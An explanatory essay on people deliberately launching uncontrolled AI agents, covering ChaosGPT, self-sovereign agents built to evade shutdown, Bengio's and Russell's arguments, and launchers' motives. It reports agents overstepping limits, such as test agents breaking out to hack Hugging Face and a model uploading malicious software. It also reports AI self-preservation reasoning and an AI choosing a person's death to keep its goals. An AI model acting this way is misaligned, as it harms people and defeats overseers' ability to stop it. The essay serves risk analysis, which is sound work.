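# Humans deliberately launching autonomous AI as a route to rogue AI

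## What it means to launch an autonomous AI on purpose

A deliberate launch means knowingly starting an AI agent while intending, or accepting the risk, that nobody will be able to control it. An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and the launcher is the person or group who starts it. Much of the research on dangerous AI deals with developers who try to keep control of their systems and fail. Deliberate launch is a simpler case, in which someone with the means to run a capable agent chooses to release it. The launcher might hate humanity, believe that AI ought to be free or ought to replace us, or simply not care what happens next.

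### Basic terms

A model is the part of an AI system produced by training, and it consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer adjusts these numbers until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A language model takes in text and returns more text, and it does nothing between requests. To work as an agent, it needs an agent program, which is software that gives the model tools and a memory and runs it in a loop. Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source agent program from early 2026, uses the usual loop, in which the model reasons about its situation, calls a tool, receives the result and starts again. The model and the agent program often come from different people. For example, a company may train the model and a volunteer may write the agent program, while the launcher supplies only the goal.

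How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how it distributes the model. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can cut them off. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Developers use fine-tuning to make models refuse dangerous requests, and other people can use it to remove those refusals.

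Alignment is the fit between what people intend and what an AI system does. Accidental misalignment occurs when a system pursues goals that its developers and users did not mean to give it. Misuse is harm that a system does because a person intends it. Loss of control is a separate state in which no human can reliably correct, contain or stop the system. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI gave the term almost the same meaning in its first report, of September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Loss of control and serious harm can each occur without the other, since an agent that nobody can stop might only sell poster designs, while an agent can do enormous damage on its owner's orders and remain under perfect control.

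Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, gives two further definitions in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He calls an autonomous AI system "potentially rogue" if it could behave in ways that would be catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. A system can meet this definition before it has hurt anyone and regardless of what its maker intended. A "rogue AI" meets the same definition and is also outside effective human control.

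Bengio also defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that "sets and attempts to achieve its own goals", including goals that are steps towards something a human asked for. An agent that received its main goal from a launcher therefore still qualifies if it works out the intermediate steps itself. Bengio treats an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce as fully autonomous, and regards that as the most dangerous scenario. He also says that controlling one's surroundings helps achieve many different goals. If he is right, a launcher could end up with a power-seeking agent without asking for one.

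### Three kinds of deliberate launch

People who launch an autonomous AI on purpose can have different goals, which affect how many people are likely to do it, what might dissuade them and how much blame they bear. It helps to distinguish between hostile, independence and reckless launches.

In a hostile launch, the launcher wants to cause harm and uses the agent as a weapon. The lack of an off switch serves this aim, because neither the police nor a launcher who has second thoughts can stop the agent. Bengio's simplest scenario is a hostile launch in which a person with the necessary skill gives an agent the explicit goal of destroying humanity.

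In an independence launch, the launcher wants the agent to run free of human control and may expect only good to come of it. Some launchers would be successionists, who think it would be good, or acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Others might simply think that AI systems deserve rights. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) list ideology, a belief in AI rights and the wish to do harm as possible reasons for release. They warn that release could bring mass destruction even if nobody told the agents to hurt anyone. They classify all of this as malicious use, a label that fits poorly when the launcher means well.

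The engineering ideal behind an independence launch is the self-sovereign agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a persistent AI system that can acquire the resources for its own operation and can plan and act without ongoing human participation. It pays its own costs and works without real-time oversight. It can change its methods when conditions change, and it can move or copy itself between computing providers so that no single actor can easily shut it down. Qu and colleagues call the most advanced stage "launch-and-detach", when the agent keeps going regardless of what its developer now wants. They suggest that someone might release such a system as an open-ended experiment, much as the early Bitcoin and GNU projects began.

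Qu and colleagues say they do not advocate building these agents, but other people are openly working towards them. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed experts, founders and developers about their motives. Conway Research advertises its agent with the words "No human operator required". *Ode to Tunnel Vision*, a forum post, describes Spore.fun, a platform where no human creator directly controls an agent after it starts, and where agents run inside sealed areas of a processor that are meant to keep out even the machine's owner.

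Conway Research's agents are less autonomous than its advertising suggests, so projects like this are better evidence that some people want autonomous AI than that they have built it. The agents run on the company's own cloud service and stop when their money runs out. They have a fixed set of rules, the first of which forbids harm to humans, and the creator keeps the right to audit every change an agent makes to itself. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever hosts a self-funding agent can still disable it by shutting down the machine it runs on, however much money it has.

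A reckless launch has an ordinary purpose, such as money or attention, and the launcher knowingly leaves out the means of stopping the agent. Knowledge is what separates it from a blunder. The paper by Qu and colleagues contains a good illustration of how the profit motive could lead there. They consider an agent that earns money and makes copies of itself, and set out three ways of arranging the finances:

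- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns. The developer has no control over the copies and no income from them.
- All the copies share one wallet with the developer, who profits from their work and can hobble them by withdrawing the funds.
- Each copy has a private wallet for its running costs and passes part of any surplus to the developer, as a kind of tax.

The tax arrangement is the worrying one here because the developer collects income from agents whose funding it can no longer cut off. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear before the one that does not.

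Real launchers may not fit a single kind. In *On the Loose*, a September 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean W. Ball reports meeting people, some with considerable resources, who said they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some had in mind a sort of performance art. Others were convinced that computation is only mathematics and so can never be unsafe. The performance artists look like reckless launchers, while the others could be reckless or could want independence for its own sake. Ball gives no names or numbers, so his report is evidence that the intention exists but gives little indication of how common it is or how many of these people would act on it.

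### ChaosGPT

The first public example was partly a joke, or at least a performance. According to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, an anonymous user posted a video on 5 April 2023 titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". The user had made ChaosGPT by modifying Auto-GPT, a new open-source agent program that broke a goal into smaller tasks and then attempted them. ChaosGPT could browse the web, read and write files, run code and communicate with other agents.

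Auto-GPT ordinarily waited for its user's approval before each action, but its "continuous" mode removed that step. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* reports that when the user switched this mode on, a warning appeared that the program might run forever or carry out actions the user would not usually authorise, and that continuing was "at your own risk". The user typed "y" at the yes-or-no prompt, and so launched the program knowing about these risks.

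The user cast the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, and gave it five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The immortality goal included continued existence and replication, according to the wording reproduced in Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023). The instructions thus already contained the idea of a self-copying agent, although the agent had no access to the model's weights, which were on OpenAI's servers.

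ChaosGPT then mostly searched the web. Its opening plan, quoted by Futurism, was to search for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results and then design strategies around them. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that the agent found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device the Soviet Union detonated in 1961, and planned to attract followers by tweeting about it. It also started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do further research on weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming, without success, and went back to searching alone. The Decoder adds that ChaosGPT's plan for manipulating the public included a proviso about staying within the law. When Vice reported on the case, the only effect on the outside world had been two tweets from an account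 with 19 followers. A few days later the account began appealing to internet personalities to join the cause.

Hendrycks and colleagues say ChaosGPT failed because it could not form effective long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. Its dependence on other people also mattered. No one lost control of it, since the user could have ended the experiment by closing the program and OpenAI could have ended it by closing the user's account. This is true whichever model ChaosGPT used (The Decoder names GPT-3.5, while Hendrycks and colleagues connect the case with GPT-4).

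The launcher also probably didn't want to cause harm. The five goals were those of a hostile launch, but the launcher set up a YouTube channel and a Twitter account for it and drew 119,000 views in a week, which suggests a desire for attention instead. The kind of launch depends on what the launcher wants, which the goal in the agent's instructions may not reliably show.

### Loss of control that nobody wanted

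The incidents of 2026 involved far more capable agents, but nobody launched them deliberately. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity examination when they exploited weaknesses in the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that stores open AI models and datasets. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's technical report described these actions as an unintended by-product of the attempt to solve the examination. Between July and September, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed four incidents in evaluations that were mistakenly connected to the internet. In one of them, its model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. Such errors are not deliberate launches, however serious the result, because nobody knowingly accepted that the agent would be beyond control.

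ChaosGPT's failure is a poor guide to what a launcher could do now, since these cases show that agents have since learned to hack computers. They don't show that agents can survive outside a developer's systems. Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional describes the Hugging Face agents as rogue but not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware, they made no attempt to obtain computers elsewhere, and someone could have shut them down as a last resort. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, likewise says that breaking in and breaking out had happened by October 2026, while full escape remained hypothetical.

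Launching an AI on purpose could remove much of the difficulty of escape. An agent that leaves a developer's control by accident must get its weights out of the developer's systems and then find computers and money, while the developer works to contain it. Someone who deliberately launches an open-weight model already has the weights, can supply the computers and money in advance, and has chosen not to switch the agent off, despite being the person best placed to do so.

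Bengio argues that someone could build a rogue AI on purpose once the method is known and widely available. How much this should worry us depends on whether anyone would do it, and who. If many people have the means, one willing person may be enough. Computer worms are a partial precedent, since individuals have released these self-spreading programs before. A released agent would also have to stay running, and researchers have begun to test how many of the necessary tasks current agents can do. Accidental misalignment might cause a disaster before any launcher does. Even if the danger is real, we still need to settle whether it counts as misuse, misalignment or something else, how much it adds to the overall risk of losing control, and how far the launcher is morally and legally responsible.

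## Bengio's argument that someone will build a rogue AI deliberately

Bengio (2023) published *How Rogue AIs may Arise* on 22 May, about seven weeks after the ChaosGPT video. Most of the essay concerns accidents. Before he gets to those, though, he argues that a person could cause a catastrophe on purpose even in a world where researchers had learned to build safe AI. In outline, the argument runs:

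1. Human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines (hypothesis 1).
2. A computer that could learn as well as a human would generally surpass human intelligence, because computers have other technical advantages (hypothesis 2).
3. People could therefore build a superintelligent AI, meaning one smarter than humans across the board, that acts autonomously towards goals (claim 1).
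4. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere (claim 2).
5. People could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles of superintelligence (claim 3).
6. Once the recipe is public and cheap enough, it takes only one or a few genocidal people for someone to build one.

### Whether anyone could build one

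Bengio says biologists agree that the brain is a complex machine. He thinks anyone who rejects the first hypothesis must either believe in a supernatural ingredient or reject computational functionalism, the view that intelligence consists of causal relationships and computations that could run on other hardware. He extends this view to consciousness, which makes the hypothesis more controversial than it needs to be. The rest of his argument only requires machines that can do what intelligent people do, whether or not the machines are conscious.

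The second hypothesis is easier to doubt. Bengio's reasons for it are that an AI can copy itself onto many computers and pool what the copies learn, and that it can read the whole internet fairly quickly. He grants that brains evolved some learning tricks that AI still lacks. But evolution was limited to about 12 watts per brain, while a cluster of 10,000 of the processors used to train language models draws around a million watts. These points make it likely that a machine with human learning ability would be fast and run as many copies, but they are weaker evidence that it could overpower everybody else.

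The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects this part of the argument. It calls "superintelligent" AI, as usually conceived, incoherent, and predicts that transformative effects will take decades, with people and organisations mostly keeping control. If that is right, the three claims describe a machine that nobody will build. Bengio offers a fallback in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a follow-up to the essay, where he says that an AI would not have to beat humans at everything to be catastrophic, since even a virus could destroy humanity. This seems correct, but it makes the argument harder to complete. Without superintelligence, nobody can infer the danger from the machine's general intelligence, so someone has to show which abilities a released agent would have and what it could do with them against existing defences.

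The claim about goals follows almost directly from Bengio's definition, because an AI only has to be capable of catastrophic harm to count as "potentially rogue". In his example, an AI asked to fix climate change designs a virus to kill much of the population because its instructions were unclear about what counted as harm. Critics reply that harm may not follow and that better alignment methods may arrive. Bengio accepts both points but urges caution.

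These concessions barely weaken Bengio's argument when the launch is hostile. People have long disputed whether a well-meant goal would lead an AI to disaster, but a hostile launcher makes that question irrelevant by choosing a disastrous goal. The AI still has to pursue the goal, but it may not need to understand it very precisely. A launcher can tolerate a lot of misunderstanding if they want indiscriminate destruction, but not if they want to kill one group and spare another.

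The argument so far concerns what people could build. Bengio himself raises the objection that a rogue AI might be possible without anyone ever making one. He answers it in the last step of the list, and the argument depends mostly on that step.

### Why one willing person might be enough

Bengio observes that anger, hatred and psychosis already lead some people to violence. The damage is limited because such people are fairly rare and an individual seldom has the means to harm humanity as a whole. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give such people the means, though they would still be rare. He thinks the fastest route to a rogue AI would be for someone with the right skills and resources to build one on purpose.

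A method for building safe AI would not block this route, because nobody would be obliged to use it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Yoshua Bengio How Rogue AIs may Arise*, said that people rarely discuss this point and that it needed an advocate. The commenter also doubted that anyone could ban intelligent agents, one of the essay's main policy proposals.

Bengio favours building an "oracle", a superhuman system that answers questions and has no goals of its own, and he is fairly confident that developers could make a safe one. But he says in the FAQ that it would not be hard to write a program that repeatedly queries the oracle about how to achieve some goal and then acts on the answers. Auto-GPT did this with ChatGPT. Whoever writes the program chooses the goal, and the oracle becomes part of an unsafe system.

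The "recipe" could be either a training method or a finished set of weights. A launcher who has only the method must still pay for the training. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, written about a year after the FAQ, Bengio says that the cost of training the most advanced systems is growing exponentially and that very few organisations will be able to afford it. A launcher who has the weights needs only enough hardware to run them. The original essay relies on this second case, because Bengio expected falling hardware prices and an active open-source community to let any hacker put their own instructions on top of a pre-trained model. The argument is therefore strong for capabilities that open-weight or stolen models have reached, and much weaker for capabilities that exist only inside a few well-guarded companies.

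### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Bengio compares AI with the atomic bomb to explain why he expects it to differ from earlier dangerous technologies. In the essay, he says that a bomb requires huge capital and expertise, and that each one would "only" destroy a city or region. The FAQ adds that nuclear material and the equipment to turn it into a weapon are hard to obtain, and that very few people can operate existing weapons, whereas anyone can download software, generally without a licence or an ethical check. Bengio concludes that the chance of catastrophe depends on how powerful a technology is, how autonomously it acts and how many people can use it, and that advanced AI could be high on all three.

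The comparison with nuclear weapons fits copies of a finished model well, but it fits training less well. Training needs a large cluster of specialised processors, which are somewhat like enriched uranium in being expensive, hard to hide and made by few suppliers. The effects of nuclear weapons are also well known, while the power of a rogue AI is still disputed. Synthetic biology, which Bengio mentions in passing, may be a closer match. Individuals can order new proteins, or microbes carrying new DNA, from commercial suppliers, and a biologist would struggle to judge whether an order could serve as a weapon. Unlike a bomb, a pathogen can also spread far beyond the place where someone releases it.

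Bengio also expects that a launcher would need little technical skill. Building a bomb requires engineers at every stage, but almost anyone could state a nefarious goal in ordinary language to an AI that understands it, even imperfectly. ChaosGPT shows that giving such an order is easy, but that the order achieves little unless the model is skilled enough to carry it out.

### Rare and incompetent villains

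In the FAQ, Bengio argues that most people may be compassionate, but major harm needs only a few with violent or misguided intentions and access to a very dangerous technology. His argument addresses the natural objection that hardly anyone wants mass death and that those who do are usually bad at causing it. When his imaginary sceptic asks why anybody in their right mind would tell a computer to destroy humanity, Bengio answers that history is full of genocides and of wars that killed many of the people on the side that started them.

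This answers the objection that people who would launch a rogue AI are rare better than the objection that they are incompetent. Genocides and wars are carried out by organisations, with armies and officials who follow orders, so they reveal little about what a lone individual would or could do. Bengio's reply to the second objection has to rest on another part of his argument, that the AI supplies the competence and the launcher no longer needs accomplices or much training. That may be true of a system far more capable than its user. But he describes the launcher as someone with "the appropriate technical skills and means", and fewer people have those than have a motive. Somebody has to obtain the model, remove its refusals, find hardware and keep the agent running at first. As these tasks become easier, more of the people willing to launch such an AI will be able to do it.

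Bengio gives no estimate of either number, although in the FAQ he invites readers to put their own probabilities on several steps of the argument. He suggests reducing the number of people willing to build a rogue AI through better education, less inequality, and food, health care and mental health care for everyone. By his own reasoning, these measures could not be a complete defence, because one such person might be enough and no society will reduce their number to zero.

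### Other capable AI systems

Many people who accept that superhuman AI is possible still doubt that a rogue one would win. They think an AI launched deliberately would be like any other criminal, but would face much better policing. It would be up against the police, the military and many other AI systems, most of them controlled by people who want to survive.

Bengio agrees that AI could help with defence, for instance by detecting pathogens and securing computers, but he says defenders would first need safe AI systems. His main reply in the FAQ is that AI could advance suddenly. Someone might find an algorithmic improvement that, combined with the massive datasets and computing resources already in use, produces a major jump in intelligence. The first such system could be far ahead of every other AI, and its handlers would have "something like dynamite in their hands". He says people and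 institutions have a chance to adapt if progress is slow enough.

A sudden jump is possible, but it does not fit the rest of the argument very well. A leading company or a state will probably benefit first, because it has the largest datasets and clusters. The lone launcher running a downloaded model is likely to be some way behind the frontier, and the defenders will have better systems. A jump helps the launcher only if they work inside the leading organisation, steal its weights, or learn of an algorithmic trick efficient enough to use with modest resources. Any of these could happen, but the launcher would then be a much less ordinary person than the one the argument started with.

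Bengio has since developed a reply that does not require the launcher to be ahead. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he responds to the idea that if everyone had their own advanced AI, the good AIs would beat the bad ones because there are more good people. He doubts that a well-meaning owner guarantees a well-behaved AI. He also says that outnumbering the bad AIs may not be enough, because a rogue AI could choose a form of attack that favours the attacker. His main example is biological weapons, which an attacker can develop in secret and release all at once. He argues that armies have seldom used them mainly because a pathogen may also infect the side that released it, a risk an AI would not face.

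*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why friendly AI might not protect people in time. Defenders' superhuman systems might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and factory production could still take months or years, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime. This is a better answer than the sudden jump, because a weaker attacker can sometimes do terrible damage to a stronger defender. But it depends heavily on biology. Where defenders can respond at the speed of software, as when they patch a computer system, having more and better AI might help a great deal. The answer also assumes that the agent can get a pathogen made, which is a physical task that people can obstruct.

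### Russell's malicious actor

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, encountered a similar difficulty four years before Bengio's essay. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes "provably beneficial" AI, which is uncertain about what people want, as the answer to accidental misalignment. Russell wrote in 2020 lecture slides that such a machine would let a human switch it off, because the human would do so to prevent a mistake that the machine also aims to avoid. He suggests that once the theory works, software might have to conform to approved templates before anyone could sell it or connect it to the internet.

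He then considers "Dr. Evil", a villain plotting world domination. Criminals, terrorists and rogue nations would have an incentive to get around any constraint on the design of intelligent machines. A machine that defers to other people's wishes is useless to someone whose plans those people would reject, so proving that such a machine is safe does nothing to stop him. The 2020 slides list misuse among the "completely unsolved" problems.

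Russell and Bengio agree that not everyone will necessarily use a safe AI design even if one exists, but they worry about different people. Bengio's launcher wants humanity destroyed and does not need to control the agent afterwards. Russell's Dr. Evil wants to rule the world, so he needs a machine that obeys him. Russell thinks the greater danger is that Dr. Evil's schemes will fail because he loses control of a badly designed machine. Dr. Evil would therefore welcome research that made AI obey its owner, though he has no use for AI that serves everybody. He counts as a deliberate launcher only if he knows he may lose control and goes ahead anyway.

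Russell still sees a point in rules, since societies have laws against murder even though people break them. But he thinks enforcement would be very difficult, and points to the existing struggle against malicious software, which has over two billion victims and costs about $600 billion a year, according to an estimate he cites. He takes no comfort in the idea of friendly superintelligences fighting hostile ones while humans are "huddling in bunkers". He would rather stop malicious AI early, starting with an international campaign against cybercrime and a broad public understanding that creating an uncontrolled AI is suicidal. That understanding might restrain Dr. Evil, who hopes to enjoy his empire, but it would have little effect on someone who wants everyone dead or would be glad to see AI take over.

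If neither a safe design nor fear will stop such a person, the remaining option is to make launching physically difficult. Russell (2023), in *Safe AI*, sketches a system in which software carries proofs of safety and hardware will not run anything without them. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum that December, he recommends research on such hardware to prevent accidental and deliberate deployment of unsafe AI. He also proposes that every copy of an open-source system should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down.

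Bengio likes the idea of chips that run only approved code, and notes that few companies make the most advanced chips, which gives governments some leverage. But he points out that using or fine-tuning an existing model is cheap and does not need the latest chips, so controls on those chips would do little once a model's weights were leaked or released. Russell's shutdown code has a related weakness, because someone deliberately launching a rogue AI with full access to its software would have a strong reason to remove the code.

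### What has changed since 2023

The premise that language models can become capable agents has gained the most support. In 2023 the main evidence for it was Auto-GPT, which did not work very well. In early 2025 Bengio and colleagues still wrote that leading systems could plan effectively over only a fairly small number of steps, although evaluations already showed Anthropic's Claude matching or beating good programmers on tasks of a few hours. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 is a further sign of how much agents have improved since Auto-GPT.

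The claim that safety training will not restrain a determined user has also held up. In 2023, Bengio supported it by noting that people had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months. Later that year, Russell told the Senate forum that removing the guardrails from open-source models was "trivially easy", citing research on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. There is now also anecdotal evidence that some people are willing to launch autonomous AI. Dean Ball, for example, has met people who want to do so. Bengio had offered only general remarks about human violence and, in the FAQ, the example of ChaosGPT.

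The premise about cost has become more complicated because, as Bengio himself noted, training frontier models is getting more expensive while running and altering finished ones is not. Superintelligence is still a forecast. Bengio estimated in the FAQ that it would probably arrive in 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence in that range, so only the early end of the range is approaching. The claim that one could build a rogue superintelligence as soon as the principles are known depends on a condition that has not yet been met.

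Bengio's 2023 essay centers on someone who explicitly orders an AI to destroy humanity. In his later work, it is enough to give the AI a strong goal of preserving itself, which he calls a possible "gift" from a small minority who would welcome AI overlords. Bengio and colleagues argue in 2025 that an AI whose main goal is to survive must avoid being switched off. The surest way to do that is to stop depending on humans and then remove their ability to interfere, in the extreme case by eliminating them. If this is right, a launcher could cause the same catastrophe without wishing anybody harm.

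The 2025 paper describes a wider range of launchers than the 2023 version. Some do not understand the danger, some understand it but decide the risk is worth taking for economic or malicious reasons, and others are successionists. In a CNBC interview reported in Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who's going to control that power?*, Bengio placed successionists among an elite "fringe" of the technology world. The paper also includes well-meaning people who give an AI a survival instinct because they want a more human-like companion. Including them weakens the objection that villains are rare, because the argument no longer depends on villains alone. It also makes the argument more speculative, because it now relies on a prediction about what a self-preserving AI would do, whereas the 2023 version relied on the launcher's instructions.

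Deliberate release takes up only a small part of the 2025 paper, which is mostly about how misaligned goals arise in training. Bengio and colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals, and that could also check the actions of AI agents and block dangerous ones. They acknowledge that someone could turn it into an unguarded agent in the same way as the oracle, so they call for security and legal measures as well as technical ones. They do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and argue that not knowing the odds of an extreme harm is a reason for precaution.

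In an October 2025 interview with the Wall Street Journal, quoted by Fortune (2025), Bengio said that building machines that are much smarter than people and have "their own preservation goals" would be like creating a competitor to humanity. According to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, he also told the newspaper about experiments in which an AI that had to either give up its assigned goals or cause a person's death chose to cause the death. Such experiments are evidence of how an AI might behave once it has a goal to protect, whoever gave it that goal, but not of how many people would deliberately give it one.

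## Who might do it, and why

In *Agential Risks* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres complained that writers on human extinction had studied the weapons closely but had hardly studied the people who might use them. Torres imagined a world in which everybody has access to a "doomsday button". Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Most of the actors usually considered dangerous do not meet both conditions. States want to survive, and political terrorists need living people for the country or revolution they want. The Irish Republican Army, as Torres wrote in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Even a suicide bomber generally dies for a group that he expects to outlive him.

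The button is a useful test for hostile launches, but less so for launches meant to give an AI independence or for reckless ones. The button also works instantly and never fails, whereas a real agent takes some effort to set up and might achieve nothing. So it matters what each group wants and whether an uncontrolled agent would get it for them better than some other weapon would.

### People who want humanity gone

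*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes it as almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) lists four different aims such people can have: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction.

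Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, came to believe that the cult had to bring on a coming apocalyptic war. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, the cult turned to violence after failing to win election to the Japanese parliament, and it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing between 12 and 14 people, depending on the account, and injuring thousands. However, Aum expected its own followers to survive the war, and Torres found no notable group that had combined a wish to destroy the world with a wish to die. An uncontrolled AI might have appealed to Aum as a way to provoke states into fighting each other, but the cult would have had no way to make the AI spare Aum's followers.

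Some radical environmentalists have advocated human extinction in print. A 1989 article in the *Earth First! Journal*, which Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, called for research into a virus that would kill only humans. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself at the press of a button if it meant millions of people would die. But Torres points out that the vast majority of environmental movements have been peaceful, and that even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement rejects violence and coercion.

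An uncontrolled AI would be an odd choice for people who want the rest of nature to flourish, because a very capable system that took land, energy and raw materials for its own ends could be at least as bad for wildlife as humans are. It would be an even stranger choice for someone like Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who wanted to bring down technological civilisation and would have been unlikely to rely on a computer to do it. Torres expects people with Kaczynski's aims to prefer pathogens or nuclear weapons.

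Negative utilitarians believe the goal of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart observed in 1958 that this seems to recommend blowing up the world, since nobody would be left to suffer. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the view. Torres reasons that a negative utilitarian would want a weapon that kills everyone or no one, because a partial catastrophe would add to the suffering, and suggests self-replicating nanobots as the best fit. A rogue AI fits much less well because it could fail halfway or leave billions of people alive in worse conditions than before, so a careful negative utilitarian should be wary of launching one.

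The last group is individuals with private grievances, whom Torres considers arguably the most numerous potential attackers. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed 13 people, and could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria if their propane bombs had worked. Torres thinks they would have pressed a doomsday button. This is only a guess, but they did want to kill as many people as possible and were prepared to die. In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring several others. Investigators tied the attack to his view that it is wrong to bring people into the world. He fit Torres's description more closely than Aum did, because he wanted to die and objected to human life in general, but he attacked a single building with an ordinary explosive.

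An AI agent would have some appeal for a person like this because it needs no accomplices or laboratory and could continue after its owner's death. But it is slow and impersonal, a drawback for an attacker who wants revenge on particular people or wants to be seen taking it.

Kallenborn and Ackerman compare superintelligence with other weapons that could threaten humanity's survival, and conclude that only biotechnology is even plausibly within terrorists' reach at present. Whether terrorists could get hold of a superintelligence would depend on what it takes to build one. If it took a large data centre, most of them could not, though a radicalised computer scientist who already worked there might. In 2023 they put the immediate risk at zero because no such system existed, and expected it to rise as soon as somebody invented one. They judged the chance of terrorists causing existential harm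 to be extremely low in the near to medium term. This seems reasonable, but it covers only the end of humanity or civilisation, and an agent well short of superintelligence could do a great deal of lesser damage.

The size of this group is hard to estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3 percent of the population, which would be about 240 million people worldwide. That figure is a poor guide to the number of potential launchers, because lacking a conscience is different from wanting everyone dead, and a selfish person has good reasons to keep the world running. Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that some people who lose their livelihoods to automation will want to retaliate. Some probably will, but someone who hates AI would more likely target an AI company than set an AI free.

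### Successionists

Misanthropes could use many weapons, such as a bomb or a virus, but these would not serve successionists, who want AI to take over.

Researchers have discussed this idea since at least the 1980s. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that people who wanted to build godlike machines would fight a catastrophic war with people who wanted to stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues collect more recent statements. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, said that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" in the long run, and that this is okay because we are part of a grander scheme leading the universe towards higher complexity. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on reinforcement learning, said that succession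 to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist succession", even though AIs could displace us from existence. Hendrycks and colleagues also report that the Google co-founder Larry Page regards AIs as humanity's rightful heirs and has called it "speciesist" for humans to keep control of them. Page's remarks come from other people's accounts, so they are weaker evidence than the direct quotations from Schmidhuber and Sutton.

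These men hold different views. A person can predict that AI will replace us without welcoming it, or can welcome it as something that happens over centuries, through institutions that decide to hand over power. Sutton goes further than Schmidhuber by saying that we ought not to resist succession, but not resisting it is very different from starting it. In these statements, none of the men urges anyone to release an uncontrolled agent now, and the statements are not evidence that any of them would do so.

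Hendrycks and colleagues blur this distinction. They present the quotations as examples of "accelerationism", the wish to develop AI as fast as possible and without restrictions, and list it among the beliefs that might lead people to unleash rogue AIs. But someone could favour very fast development and still want a company to keep the resulting system on its own servers, where it earns money. The people who told Dean Ball they planned to release agents gave other reasons. There is currently no evidence linking the belief that AI should eventually succeed us with a willingness to launch an agent that nobody can stop.

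Successionists have so far mostly given talks, so any account of what they might do is speculation, but a thoughtful one would have some reasons not to release an AI. If succession is inevitable, it will happen without their help. If they hope for a successor wiser than we are, an agent that runs scams to pay for servers would probably disappoint them. A messy release could also lead governments to restrict AI much more tightly. They might decide differently if they thought governments were about to stop AI development for good, since releasing a system could then look like the last chance for succession.

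Successionists are a concern because a few of them have run companies or laboratories that develop the best AI models, while an ordinary misanthrope can use only models that anyone can download. Staff at these organizations might also have access to the weights, but a few famous examples give little idea of how common successionism is among them.

### People who would free an AI for its own sake

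A person could want to free an AI without having any opinion about humanity's future. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in 2023 that people would form emotional bonds with chatbots, which can comfort and advise them without requiring anything in return, and that some of these people would demand rights or autonomy for them. Such bonds were already forming, since hundreds of thousands of people were paying for chatbots marketed as friends or lovers, but the demands were still a forecast. It is much easier to find people who say that AIs deserve rights than to find someone who has released one for that reason.

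Users who are attached to a chatbot also usually lack the means to free it, because most companions run on a company's servers. They could copy its instructions and saved conversations to an open-weight model and give that model an agent program and some money, but the result might not be the same companion.

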